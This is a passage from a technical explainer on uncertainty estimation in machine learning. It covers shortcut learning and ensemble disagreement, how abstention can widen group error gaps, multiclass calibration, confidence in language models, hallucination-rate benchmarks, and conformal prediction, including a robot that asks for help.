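When the training images were fully coloured, accuracy was 41%, close to the 33% expected from guessing, so the members had learned little except colour. They probably disagreed because the test images had no colour, so each member's answer depended on random differences in training. A red 7 would be a harder test, because every member that relies on colour should confidently put it in the class 1–3. In the lung example, the members have learned to treat the absence of a mark as a sign of health, so they could all agree that a sick patient at the clinic is healthy.

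Wimmer and colleagues caution that ambiguous data can cause disagreement too, and that ensemble members can agree because they all learned the same shortcut. Weaker shortcuts also had less effect. When only half of the images had the coloured pixel, disagreement looked much like that of the ensemble trained without colour. High disagreement is therefore a reason to look for a shortcut, but a shortcut may be present even when disagreement is low.

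### How abstention can widen error gaps

A network that relies on a shortcut can be most confident when it is wrong, which undermines a rule that withholds uncertain answers. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, explain this using the margin, which is the network's confidence in a case, with a minus sign if the answer is wrong. Confidence here is 0 when both labels are equally likely and rises as one becomes more likely than the other.

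Suppose the margins in each group of patients follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 1.5 for most patients and −0.25 for sick patients without a mark. If the system answers only when its confidence is at least 1, the results are as follows.

| | Accuracy without abstention | Share of cases answered | Accuracy on answered cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most patients | 93% | 70% | 99% |
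| Sick patients without a mark | 40% | 33% | 32% |

Abstention makes the system look safer overall while making it less accurate for the patients it already served worst. Jones and colleagues proved that, for a broad family of symmetric margin distributions, raising the confidence threshold improves a group's accuracy if the network was right more than half the time for that group before any abstention, and reduces it if the network was wrong more than half the time.

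In tests on five datasets with known shortcuts, average accuracy rose on every dataset when models withheld their least confident answers. Accuracy for the worst group fell on photographs of celebrities and showed mixed results on three other datasets, including chest X-rays. On the fifth dataset, made up of pairs of sentences, withholding half of the answers raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%. Every group gained, but the gap between these two grew from 12 to 20 percentage points. Confidence scores from Monte Carlo dropout gave similar results.

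More recent work has also found uneven effects. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that abstention can amplify disparities when uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups. In *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025), uncertainty-based abstention improved overall performance on income data, but the share of high earners that the system missed differed by up to 40 percentage points between groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied software that predicts students' answers and found abstention rates of 19% to 22% for every gender group, though the rates rose with age. Even when groups have equal abstention rates, accuracy on the answered cases can still differ.

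Jones and colleagues reduced the problem by training networks to minimise the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. Abstention then improved accuracy for every group. The method requires a group label for each training case, so the team must already know about the mark. It also requires training cases in every group, which the lung dataset does not have.

### Training members to disagree

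Another approach is to make the members use different features. DivDis, the method of Lee and colleagues, trains one network with several outputs, called heads. Every head must fit the training labels, but on a separate set of unlabelled images the method penalises statistical dependence between their predictions. For two heads that predict *a* and *b*, the penalty is the mutual information

$$\sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log_2\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

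Suppose a third hospital supplies unlabelled scans in which half the patients are sick and half the scans have a mark, independently of the disease. Two heads that both follow the mark always agree, which gives a penalty of 1 bit. A head that follows the mark and a head that follows the tissue agree on half the scans, as independent predictions would, so the penalty is 0. Rewarding disagreement itself would work less well, because one head could output the opposite of the other on the new scans while using the same feature. Once the heads differ, the team labels a few of the scans on which they disagree most and keeps the head that gets most of them right.

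On the bird photographs with perfectly matched backgrounds, DivDis reached 82.4% on the worst combination of bird and background, compared with 34.8% for the ordinary ensemble. Using the same kind of labels to choose the better member of an ordinary ensemble gave only 36.0%, so the gain came from training the heads to differ. DivDis also detected tumours on tissue slides from a new hospital with 90.4% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for the next best method. On celebrity photographs, it reached only 55.0% on the worst group. A competing method reached 81.1% when the researchers tuned it with group labels, but 40.6% without them.

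D-BAT, from Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, trains separate networks one after another. The first trains normally, and the next pays a penalty for agreeing with it on unlabelled images. If the networks give the disease probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the penalty is

$$-\log\bigl[\,p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)\,p_2\,\bigr]$$

which is the negative logarithm of the chance that independent draws from the two predictions differ. If both networks say 99%, the penalty is 3.9. If one says 99% and the other 1%, it is 0.02. Pagliardini and colleagues proved for a simple case with two equally predictive features that, if the first network uses one feature, the second will use only the other. The proof requires unlabelled data in which the features occur in new combinations.

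The table gives the accuracy of an ordinary network and of the better of two D-BAT networks. In the last column, the unlabelled images came from a different source than the test images.

| Test | Ordinary network | D-BAT, unlabelled images like the test | D-BAT, other unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits stacked with photographs of vehicles | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

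D-BAT also made ensembles less confident about photographs of unfamiliar objects. After training on five kinds of object, ordinary ensembles gave confidences above 90% for many photographs of other kinds, while most of the D-BAT ensemble's confidences were below 70%. The D-BAT ensemble was slightly less accurate on familiar objects, at 91.2% compared with 92%.

The method's main weakness is that it depends on which unlabelled images are used. If scans from the third hospital are darker, a new network can keep using the mark and reverse its answer whenever a scan is dark. It then disagrees as required without learning anything about tissue. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that badly chosen images can introduce a new shortcut.

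The training loss is another concern. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) shows that some losses designed to maximise disagreement are inconsistent, meaning that minimising them need not produce the greatest possible disagreement. The paper analyses a related use, in which a second model tests a fixed one, and lists D-BAT among the methods built on the same idea.

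*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) does not need separate unlabelled images. It trains several heads to classify clean satellite images correctly and to disagree on blurred copies. This may help detect unfamiliar images, but it is unlikely to solve the confounding problem, because a blurred scan from the specialist hospital still shows both the mark and the diseased tissue unless the blur erases one of them.

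### Checks for a suspected shortcut

The team can start by counting its training cases for each combination of label and suspected feature. The lung example has no sick patients without a mark and no healthy patients with one. If a combination is empty or nearly empty, the labels provide little evidence about which feature matters, however large the dataset is.

Next, the team can change only the mark, adding it to healthy scans and erasing it from diseased ones, and record how much the network's probabilities change. Editing can leave traces that affect the network, so the team should make a similar edit elsewhere in the image for comparison. The team can also shuffle the marks between scans, as Shah and colleagues did with digits, to measure how much the network relies on them over a whole test set. If accuracy falls to chance, the network depends entirely on the mark.

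These edits test only the features that somebody has thought of. Heat maps of the image regions that influence each prediction can suggest others. When Lee and colleagues trained two heads on images that each stacked a digit with a photograph, heat maps showed that one head used the digit and the other used the photograph.

The team also needs real cases that break the correlation, because an edited scan may differ from a natural one. It could scan some of the specialist hospital's patients on the clinic's machine, or look for sick patients at a hospital that uses one scanner for everyone. A few labelled cases may be enough to choose between two rules. But confirming an error rate below 1% takes about 300 cases without an error, and the features must conflict in all of them.

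Finally, the team compares errors and disagreement on the conflicting cases with those on ordinary ones.

| Result on conflicting cases | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Few errors | The network relies little on the mark | Test other suspected features |
| Many errors, high disagreement | Members use different features, or respond differently to the conflict | Defer these cases and add similar ones to the training data |
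| Many errors, low disagreement | Members share the shortcut | Do not use disagreement as an alarm, and change the training data |

The team should repeat the tests for every network it plans to use, including retrained versions of the same network, because the BERT models used different shortcuts even though only their random seeds differed.

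## Handling outputs with many parts

The calibration tests described so far mostly concern one number, the network's confidence in its top answer. But a network may also output a probability for each of 1,000 labels, a label for every pixel of a scan, or a paragraph of text. There are then too many possible predictions to test them all, so the team has to decide which questions about the output need reliable probabilities.

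### Why full calibration takes too much data

Let *v* be the list of probabilities that a classifier gives to its labels, and let *y* be a list with 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. Full calibration requires

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid v\,] = v$$

Of the images that receive 50% for "cat", 30% for "dog" and 20% for "fox", 50% must show cats, 30% dogs and 20% foxes.

A team could test this by rounding the probabilities and grouping images that have the same list of rounded values. In steps of ten percentage points, there are 92,378 possible lists for 10 labels and about 4 × 10¹³ for 100 labels. Those steps are too coarse for 100 labels, many of which will have probabilities near 1%, and steps of one point give about 4.5 × 10⁵⁸ possible lists.

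*On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum, 2024) proves that even telling a perfectly calibrated predictor from a badly calibrated one takes a number of cases that grows exponentially with the number of labels. This bound is information-theoretic, meaning that a smaller sample does not contain enough information to tell the two apart, whatever the test or computing power.

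A dataset can lack the information needed to tell whether a program is calibrated. Suppose a program gives 2% to each of 50 labels out of 100, and the choice of 50 varies between images. There are about 10²⁹ possible sets of 50. If the correct label is a random member of the set each time, the program is calibrated. If each set always comes with the same correct label, chosen at random in advance, the program is badly miscalibrated, because one of its 2% figures should be 100%. The data look the same in both cases until some set occurs twice, which would take hundreds of trillions of images.

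### Why separate tests for each label are too weak

Class-wise calibration is much easier to test. It is defined one label at a time. For example, 20% of the images that a model gives a 20% probability of "cat" must show cats. Gopalan and colleagues illustrate its weakness with a user who wants the probability that an image shows either a cat or a dog. The user would naturally add the two probabilities, but the sum can be miscalibrated even if each probability is calibrated.

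The table shows how this can happen with four labels and three equally common groups of images.

| Group | Stated % (cat, dog, car, truck) | True % | Stated chance of an animal | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 40, 10, 10 | 50, 50, 0, 0 | 80% | 100% |
| B | 40, 10, 40, 10 | 30, 10, 40, 20 | 50% | 40% |
| C | 10, 40, 10, 40 | 10, 30, 20, 40 | 50% | 40% |

The program gives "cat" a 40% chance in groups A and B, and 40% of the images in those two groups together show cats. For every other label, each stated probability also matches how often the label is correct. Yet the stated chance that an image shows an animal is wrong in all three groups.

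### Definitions between the two extremes

Gopalan and colleagues propose projected smooth calibration, which covers every question of the form "is the label in this set?" It requires

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,w(v)\cdot(y-v)\,\right]\bigr| \le \alpha$$

for every *w* whose entries are smooth functions of a weighted sum of the stated probabilities. The idea is that the errors, *y* − *v*, should have no pattern that such a function can pick up. For the question about animals, the weights are 1 for "cat" and "dog" and 0 for the rest. If α is small, the summed probability for any set of labels is close to the output of some perfectly calibrated predictor for that set.

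With *k* labels, the number of cases the test needs and its running time are both about *k* to a power proportional to 1/α. For a fixed α this is polynomial in *k*, but it may still be impractical. If the power were exactly 1/α, a tolerance of α = 0.1 with 100 labels would require 10²⁰ cases. Gopalan and colleagues also showed that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can be polynomial in both *k* and 1/α. The guarantee also does not ensure that the calibrated predictors for different sets of labels fit together into one consistent predictor.

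Zhao and colleagues define decision calibration by comparing two average losses from the decisions users make with a model's probabilities. The first is the loss a user would expect if the labels followed the stated probabilities, which the user can compute without knowing any outcomes. The second is the actual loss. The two must match for every loss function in an agreed collection and for every decision rule that is optimal under one of those loss functions. Users can then predict their average losses, and none of them would do better with another user's rule.

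Suppose the program in the table controls a gate that should open for animals. The loss is 12 if the gate stays shut for an animal and 10 if it opens for a vehicle, so it should open when the probability of an animal exceeds about 45%, which is true of all three groups. The expected loss under this rule is 4 per image, and it matches the real loss because the errors in the three groups cancel. If the gate opened only when the stated probability was 80%, the expected loss would be 4.67 but the real loss would be 3.2. The program is therefore not decision-calibrated for a collection that includes both rules, and a user who relies on its probabilities chooses the rule with the higher real loss.

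Zhao and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds on average, not for each individual decision. It also covers only decision rules that use the stated probabilities and no other facts about the case. The amount of data needed is manageable when users have a limited number of options, but Gopalan and colleagues point out that the proof does not bound the computing time. They show that the underlying task is as hard as finding the best linear classifier for arbitrarily noisy labels, a problem that probably has no fast general algorithm.

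A definition from 2025 changes how errors add up. Bairaktari and Nguyen (2025), in *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under ℓp Error*, group cases by their rounded list of probabilities. For each group *b* and label *j*, the error *e* is the gap between the average stated probability and the true frequency, multiplied by the group's share of all cases. The total error is

$$\Bigl(\sum_{b,j} e_{b,j}^{\,p}\Bigr)^{1/p}$$

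With *p* = 1, this is the ordinary calibration error applied to full lists. As *p* grows, the largest errors dominate, and in the limit only the largest one counts. Bairaktari and Nguyen proved that for every *p* above 1, an algorithm can recalibrate any given classifier using a manageable number of cases, with almost no increase in squared error. The bound depends on the number of labels only through its logarithm. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors and uses a target error ε of 0.1.

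| *p* | Cases needed | With ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 1/ε² | 100 |
| 2 | 4/ε⁴ | 40,000 |
| 1.1 | 2²⁰/ε²² | about 10²⁸ |

The method needs less data because it can ignore rare predictions. Suppose a classifier's predictions fall into 10,000 groups, each with 0.01% of the cases, and the probability of one label is off by 50 percentage points in every group. That label contributes 0.5 to the total error with *p* = 1, but only 0.005 with *p* = 2 and 0.00005 as *p* goes to infinity. The score can therefore be low despite large errors when nearly every case gets a different list of probabilities, which is common with many labels.

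Most teams can avoid these difficulties by listing the few questions their safety method depends on. If a car's safety method depends only on whether an object is a living thing, its engineers can add up the probabilities of all the classes of living things and run an ordinary calibration test on the sum.

### Parts that depend on each other

As with the 100-step sequence in the first section, the probability that the whole output is right depends on how errors in the parts are related, as well as on each part's probability of being right. If each of 1,000 pixel labels has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that the whole image is right is about 0.004% if errors are independent and 99% if they always occur together.

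The difference matters for any quantity that combines the parts. A scan might have 1,000 voxels on the edge of a tumour, each with a 50% chance of being diseased. The expected number of diseased voxels is 500 whether or not the voxels are independent. If they are independent, the standard deviation is about 16, and a doctor can plan treatment around a fairly precise volume. If they all depend on whether one patch of tissue is diseased, the number is either 0 or 1,000. An uncertainty map with one value per voxel, like the one for whole-body scans described in the first section, looks the same in both cases.

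A joint prediction can represent the dependence. One way to build it is to predict the parts in order, each given the earlier ones:

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_n) = p(y_1)\,p(y_2\mid y_1)\cdots p(y_n\mid y_1,\dots,y_{n-1})$$

Language models generate text this way. An ensemble can also produce a joint prediction if the program multiplies the probabilities within each member before averaging across members. In the example of the box with two bent coins, one member assigns heads a probability of 90% and the other assigns it 10%. Multiplying first gives two heads in a row a probability of (0.81 + 0.01)/2, or 41%, which is correct. Averaging first gives 50% for each flip and 25% for both, because it loses the information that the same coin produces both flips.

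Scoring each part separately cannot reveal this mistake. If each flip is scored on its own, a forecaster who treats the flips as independent and fair has an average log loss of 1 bit per flip, and so does one who knows about the box. The joint log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave the whole sequence. For two flips, it averages 2 bits for the first forecaster and 1.68 for the second. For ten flips, the averages are 10 and about 5.7, because the second forecaster can use the early flips to infer which coin is being flipped.

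Some forecasting programs supply only samples, such as 50 possible temperature maps, and no probability for an exact outcome. Forecasters can then use the energy score, which is lower for better forecasts:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert X-y\rVert - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert$$

where *X* and *X′* are independent samples from the forecast and *y* is the outcome. The first term rewards samples near the outcome, and the second stops a forecast from gaining by being too narrow. With heads as 1 and tails as 0, the energy score for two flips averages 0.427 for the independent forecast and 0.397 for the correct one. That is a difference of 7%, compared with 16% in log loss, so the energy score may need more test cases to expose a wrong assumption about dependence.

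A similar test would apply to the El Niño forecasts described earlier, which cover 24 months. Someone planning for a drought may need the probability that El Niño lasts six months in a row, which the six monthly probabilities do not determine. A team can compute it from a joint forecast and compare it with how often such runs occur, but each forecast then supplies one outcome instead of six. Likewise, 300 scans with 1,000 pixels each provide 300,000 pixel results but only 300 whole-image results.

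### Token probabilities and the truth of an answer

A language model gives a probability to each token, and multiplying these gives the probability that the model will produce that exact sentence, which differs from the probability that the sentence is true. A true sentence of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, has a probability of only 12%. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, note that a model asked for the capital of France may reply "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". The probability of that answer is split among these replies.

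The remedy is to sample several replies and group them by meaning. Suppose ten replies are all worded differently, but seven mean Paris, two mean Rome and one means Berlin. The entropy over wordings is 3.3 bits, the maximum for ten replies. The entropy over meanings, called semantic entropy, is 1.16 bits. The share of the largest group, here 70%, serves as a confidence score.

Ten samples give only a rough estimate. If the model's true share for Paris is 70%, the measured share has a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. The method also needs a second model or a set of rules to decide which replies mean the same, and mistakes in this grouping change the score. A model that repeats the same false answer every time has a semantic entropy of zero, just as ensemble members can agree on a wrong answer.

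Nakkiran and colleagues tested whether the share of the largest group is calibrated. They asked models from several families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, to answer questions from four datasets in a single word, in a full sentence or with step-by-step reasoning. Some models were base models, trained only to predict text, and others were instruction-tuned, meaning trained further to follow requests. Only base models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were reliably calibrated.

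Their explanation begins with the training loss. Suppose a base model gives 70% of its probability to one meaning on questions where that meaning is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its loss by shifting some probability away from all the wordings of that answer. If this adjustment is easy to learn, training should already have made it. But the model generates its answer one token at a time, so it can make the adjustment only if its internal state indicates, before the first token, which meaning it is likely to produce. With step-by-step reasoning, the final answer may depend on steps the model has not yet generated.

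Nakkiran and colleagues proved that this kind of calibration is equivalent to having no such improvement left. They proved weaker statements for the other steps of the argument. The experiments support the overall prediction, but they used open models of moderate size and questions with short answers.

### What training after pretraining does to confidence

Nearly all the models people use have had further training, which tends to make them overconfident. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on multiple-choice exam questions. They computed the calibration error over the probabilities of all four options, once with plain text and once with the chat format, which marks who wrote each message.

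| Version | Average calibration error |
|---|---|
| Base | 0.06 |
| Instruction-tuned, plain text | 0.19 |
| Instruction-tuned, chat format | 0.22 |

Accuracy rose by about five percentage points from the first row to the last, while the models' probabilities became less reliable. Training, rather than the chat format, caused most of this loss of reliability.

One cause is how developers score answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A guess with a 5% chance of being right then earns 0.05 points on average, which is more than admitting ignorance earns. If benchmarks deducted one point for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 50%.

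Rewards during training have a similar effect. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) trained three small models with a range of rewards. The models rewarded only for correct answers were the most overconfident. Such a reward does not depend on the stated confidence, so it does not penalise inaccurate confidence. By contrast, a reward based on the Brier score is highest on average when the stated confidence equals the chance of being right.

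A model can state its confidence before or after it reasons, and the right number may differ. The right number before reasoning is the share of attempts at the question that would succeed, while afterwards it is the chance that this attempt succeeded. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters to give both estimates, with a separate target for each. It reports that the estimate made before reasoning can receive too weak a training signal and collapse to a handful of values. With its method, the larger model was among the best calibrated of those compared, and the smaller one had the best balance of calibration and accuracy.

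### Asking a model how sure it is

Asking a model for its confidence takes less computation than sampling ten replies. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tried three methods. They asked whether an answer was correct and measured the probability of "true", asked for a percentage, and asked for a phrase from "very low" to "very high". They asked about all four options of each question in turn so that wrong answers were included.

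Instruction-tuned models in the chat format were poorly calibrated. Averaged over the six models, their calibration error was 0.29 for the probability of "true", 0.50 for phrases and 0.61 for percentages. Only one option in four is correct, so a model that always gave 100% would have an error of 0.75. Base models had lower errors with each method, but their error with percentages was still 0.39.

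Stated confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher on average, depending on the method, when the chat format marked an answer as the model's own than when it marked the same answer as the user's. A team can use this by presenting the model's answer as the user's suggestion before asking how confident the model is. Doing so lowered the average calibration error by 0.10 to 0.26 without retraining, although one 70-billion-parameter model barely improved when it gave its confidence in percentages or phrases. Part of the gain may come from lower confidence in every answer, which would improve an overconfident model's calibration without making it better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

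Recalibration on held-out questions can correct stated percentages that are too high, as long as they are higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Recalibration can do little if a model gives 95% for nearly every answer.

A trained probe is a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations, rather than its words, to predict whether an answer is right. Activations are the numbers inside the network as it processes a question or an answer. The probe adds almost no computation, but the team has to collect and label answers to train it. If the team has 8,000 labelled answers with 4,096 activations each, it has about two examples per dimension. At that ratio, a linear classifier trained without a penalty on large weights can be extremely overconfident. The probe may also learn a shortcut, such as which topics are hard, and then fail on a new topic, so the team needs to test it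 on subjects left out of the training data.

### What a guessing rate measures

Some tests skip the probabilities and observe whether a model answers or abstains. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe one from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. It asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software, and the models may not search for the answers. The instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than a wrong answer. Another model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The firm calls its measure of guessing the hallucination rate:

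$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partially correct} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly, so questions it got right are not counted.

In November 2026, the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the lowest of any model. The firm also publishes an index, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Combining the October rates and index scores gives a rough estimate of how often each model was wrong.

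| Model | Correct, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 50% | 17% | 21% |

The last column ignores partially correct answers. GPT-6.2 Astra answered more factual questions correctly than any other model except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. If it answered 70% of the questions correctly, a rate of 59% would mean it answered about 18% of all questions incorrectly.

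Two models that are wrong equally often can have very different rates. If both answer 10% of questions incorrectly, one that answers 80% correctly has a rate of 50%, while one that answers 30% correctly has a rate of 14%. A model that never answers has a rate of 0%, and its index of 0 would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the original 2025 comparison.

A model can have a high hallucination rate even when its confidence estimates are accurate. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model has 100% confidence in half its answers and 60% in each of the rest. If it answers everything, it gets 80% right and 20% wrong, for an index of 60 and a hallucination rate of 100%. If it abstains on the uncertain half, the index falls to 50 and the rate to 0%. Maximising the index therefore gives this model the worst possible rate. Real models are not perfectly calibrated, but the rate alone cannot show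 whether the cause is inaccurate confidence estimates or a policy of answering despite uncertainty.

The rate also depends on the questions. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15% for Argon, compared with 4% a month later. In between, the firm had removed questions that were public or had become too easy, revised ambiguous or faulty ones, and added new ones, according to its announcement (Artificial Analysis, 2026). GPT-6 Astra's rate fell only from 51% to 50% over the same period.

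A team that wants a model to abstain at the right time should therefore test it on the team's own kind of question, using the team's own costs. The costs in the earlier deferral example set the limit at a 1% chance of error, so even Argon would be wrong too often, since 4% of the answers it gave were wrong.

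## Adding a coverage guarantee with conformal prediction

Tests of calibration and abstention show how well an estimate did on past cases. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, adds a proven guarantee about the next case. It replaces the network's single answer with a set that contains the true answer with a chosen probability (the coverage), such as 90%.

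### The procedure and its proof

The most common version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained network and *n* labelled calibration cases that were not used in training. The user chooses an acceptable error rate α and then takes four steps.

1. Choose a score *s*(*x*, *y*) that is high when the network considers answer *y* a poor fit for input *x*. For a classifier, a common choice is 1 minus the probability of *y*. For regression, it can be the distance between *y* and the predicted value.
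2. Compute the score of the true answer in each calibration case.
3. Sort these scores and take the one in position *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, counting from the smallest. (The brackets mean rounding up.) This is the threshold.
4. For a new input, output every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

With *n* = 99 and α = 0.1, *k* is 100 × 0.9 = 90. Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.85. The set then contains every label with a probability of at least 15%. If a zip-code reader gives 60% to "4" and 30% to "9", it outputs both 4 and 9, because the other digits share the remaining 10%.

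The proof assumes only that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the *n* + 1 cases is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. The true answer's score in the new case is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to *n* + 1 among all the scores. The set contains the true answer if that rank is *k* or lower, so

$$P(\text{set contains the true answer}) \ge \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha$$

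In the example, this is 90/100. Ties between scores can only raise the coverage. If the network had trained on the calibration cases, their scores would tend to be lower than the new case's score, so the new score would not be equally likely to take each rank.

The guarantee holds however inaccurate or overconfident the network is, and even if it relies on shortcuts, as long as the new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. A network that gave random scores to the ten digits would still reach 90% coverage, with sets of about nine digits on average.

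High coverage requires a minimum amount of calibration data. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes that if α is below 1/(*n* + 1), the threshold is infinite and the set contains every answer. A useful set with 99.9% coverage therefore needs at least 999 calibration cases. The guarantee is an average over possible calibration samples, so the long-run coverage varies from one sample to another. With a 90% target, its standard deviation is about 3 percentage points for samples of 99 cases and about 1 point for samples of 1,000.

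### Coverage for groups and individuals

The guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over all inputs. Suppose a group makes up a tenth of the population, and the sets contain the right diagnosis for only 50% of its members but for 94.4% of the other patients. The overall coverage is still 0.9 × 94.4% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 90%, as promised.

A patient would prefer conditional coverage, which holds for her own age, history and symptoms. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains why no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. If a method has 90% coverage at almost every input, whatever the distribution, its intervals for a numerical outcome must have infinite expected length at almost every input, except those with a positive probability of occurring again exactly. The data contain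 no other patient with precisely the same measurements, so they cannot rule out that outcomes behave differently at that point.

Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. A crude way to meet it is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the errors fall in one such group, its error rate is then at most 0.5% / 10% = 5%. The resulting sets are much larger, but Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better if it has to guarantee this coverage for every possible group of that size.

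A team can get a guarantee for each of a few groups chosen in advance by running the four steps separately within each group, and the same proof applies. But if a group makes up a tenth of the cases, the team needs about 990 cases to get 99 from that group. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) generalises the method to a chosen collection of groups or shifts. For language models, *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) lets the threshold depend on features of the case, which gave more reliable results within subgroups than a single threshold did. None of these methods protects the sick patients without a scanner mark if nobody has noticed the mark.

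### Sets that are too large or hard to describe

A weak network needs large prediction sets to reach its target coverage. In *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models* (2026), the sets for high-school computer science questions contained 3.8 of the four options on average at a target coverage of 95%. A set that large correctly indicates that the model is unsure, but it gives almost no help in choosing an answer.

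Prediction sets are also hard to use when the output has many parts. A map that labels each of 1,000 voxels as tumour or not has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, so a program cannot list the ones in its set. It could describe the set as all maps that differ from the prediction in at most 40 voxels, but a doctor who wants to know whether the tumour might touch an artery would still need to search the set for a map where it does.

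With open-ended text, a prediction set can usually contain only answers that have been sampled. If ten samples include a correct answer for only 80% of questions, no threshold can raise coverage above 80%. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) calls this limit the matchability ceiling. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) avoids it by letting the set include an extra element that represents all unseen answers. This restores coverage, but a set with that element excludes very little.

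Another approach is to delete doubtful claims from a single answer. For each calibration question, the program finds the lowest cut-off at which all remaining claims are true and uses it as the conformal score. With the resulting threshold, all claims left in a new answer are true with probability 1 − α. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on biographies, mathematics and search questions. An answer with no claims left counts as correct, and at high targets the filter often left answers empty or uninformative.

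### A robot that asks for help

In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) describe KnowNo, a system that uses conformal sets to decide when a robot should defer to a person. For example, a person might ask the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The language model gives each option a probability, and a threshold calculated from 400 calibration scenarios determines which options stay in the set. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

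The robot can choose a wrong step only if the set omits the right one, so the coverage guarantee also limits how often the plan is wrong. The guarantee assumes that the person always answers correctly and that new scenarios come from the same distribution as the calibration scenarios. To complete the task, the robot must also carry out each step successfully.

For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues treat the whole sequence as one case and score it by the lowest probability the model gave to the right option at any step. The sets then contain the right option at every step with the chosen probability. Because this guarantee is joint, there is no need to add up separate error bounds.

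The researchers tested KnowNo on a real robot arm that sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. The comparison method, Simple Set, adds options from most to least probable until their total probability passes a limit. They tuned that limit in simulation to match KnowNo's rate of correct plans.

| 50 trials per method with help | KnowNo | Simple Set | No help |
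|---|---|---|---|
| Correct plan | 76% | 76% | 41% |
| Task completed | 74% | 72% | 38% |
| Steps with a request for help | 58% | 72% | 0% |
| Trials with a request for help | 92% | 100% | 0% |

KnowNo met its target for correct plans, though chance alone could move a result from 50 trials by about six percentage points. It reached the target by asking for help at least once in nearly every trial. Whether asking that often is acceptable depends on how burdensome each request is.

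In a second test, with a mobile robot in an office kitchen, Ren and colleagues replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, a worse model that was biased towards certain option letters. Without running the robot, they found that 87% of plans were still correct, against a target of 85%, but the rate of requests for help rose from 67% to 86%.

### Reweighting the calibration cases after a shift

If a team calibrates a car's network in San Francisco and the car then drives through snow in Boston, the new cases are not exchangeable with the old ones, so the coverage guarantee no longer holds. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, measured the effect on 1,503 recordings of noise from aircraft wing sections, each described by five features. Intervals with a 90% target covered 90.2% of similar test cases but only 82.2% of a deliberately shifted set.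 Chen and colleagues saw a comparable failure when they calibrated the filter on claims from GPT-4 and applied it to a different model's answers. The share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics.

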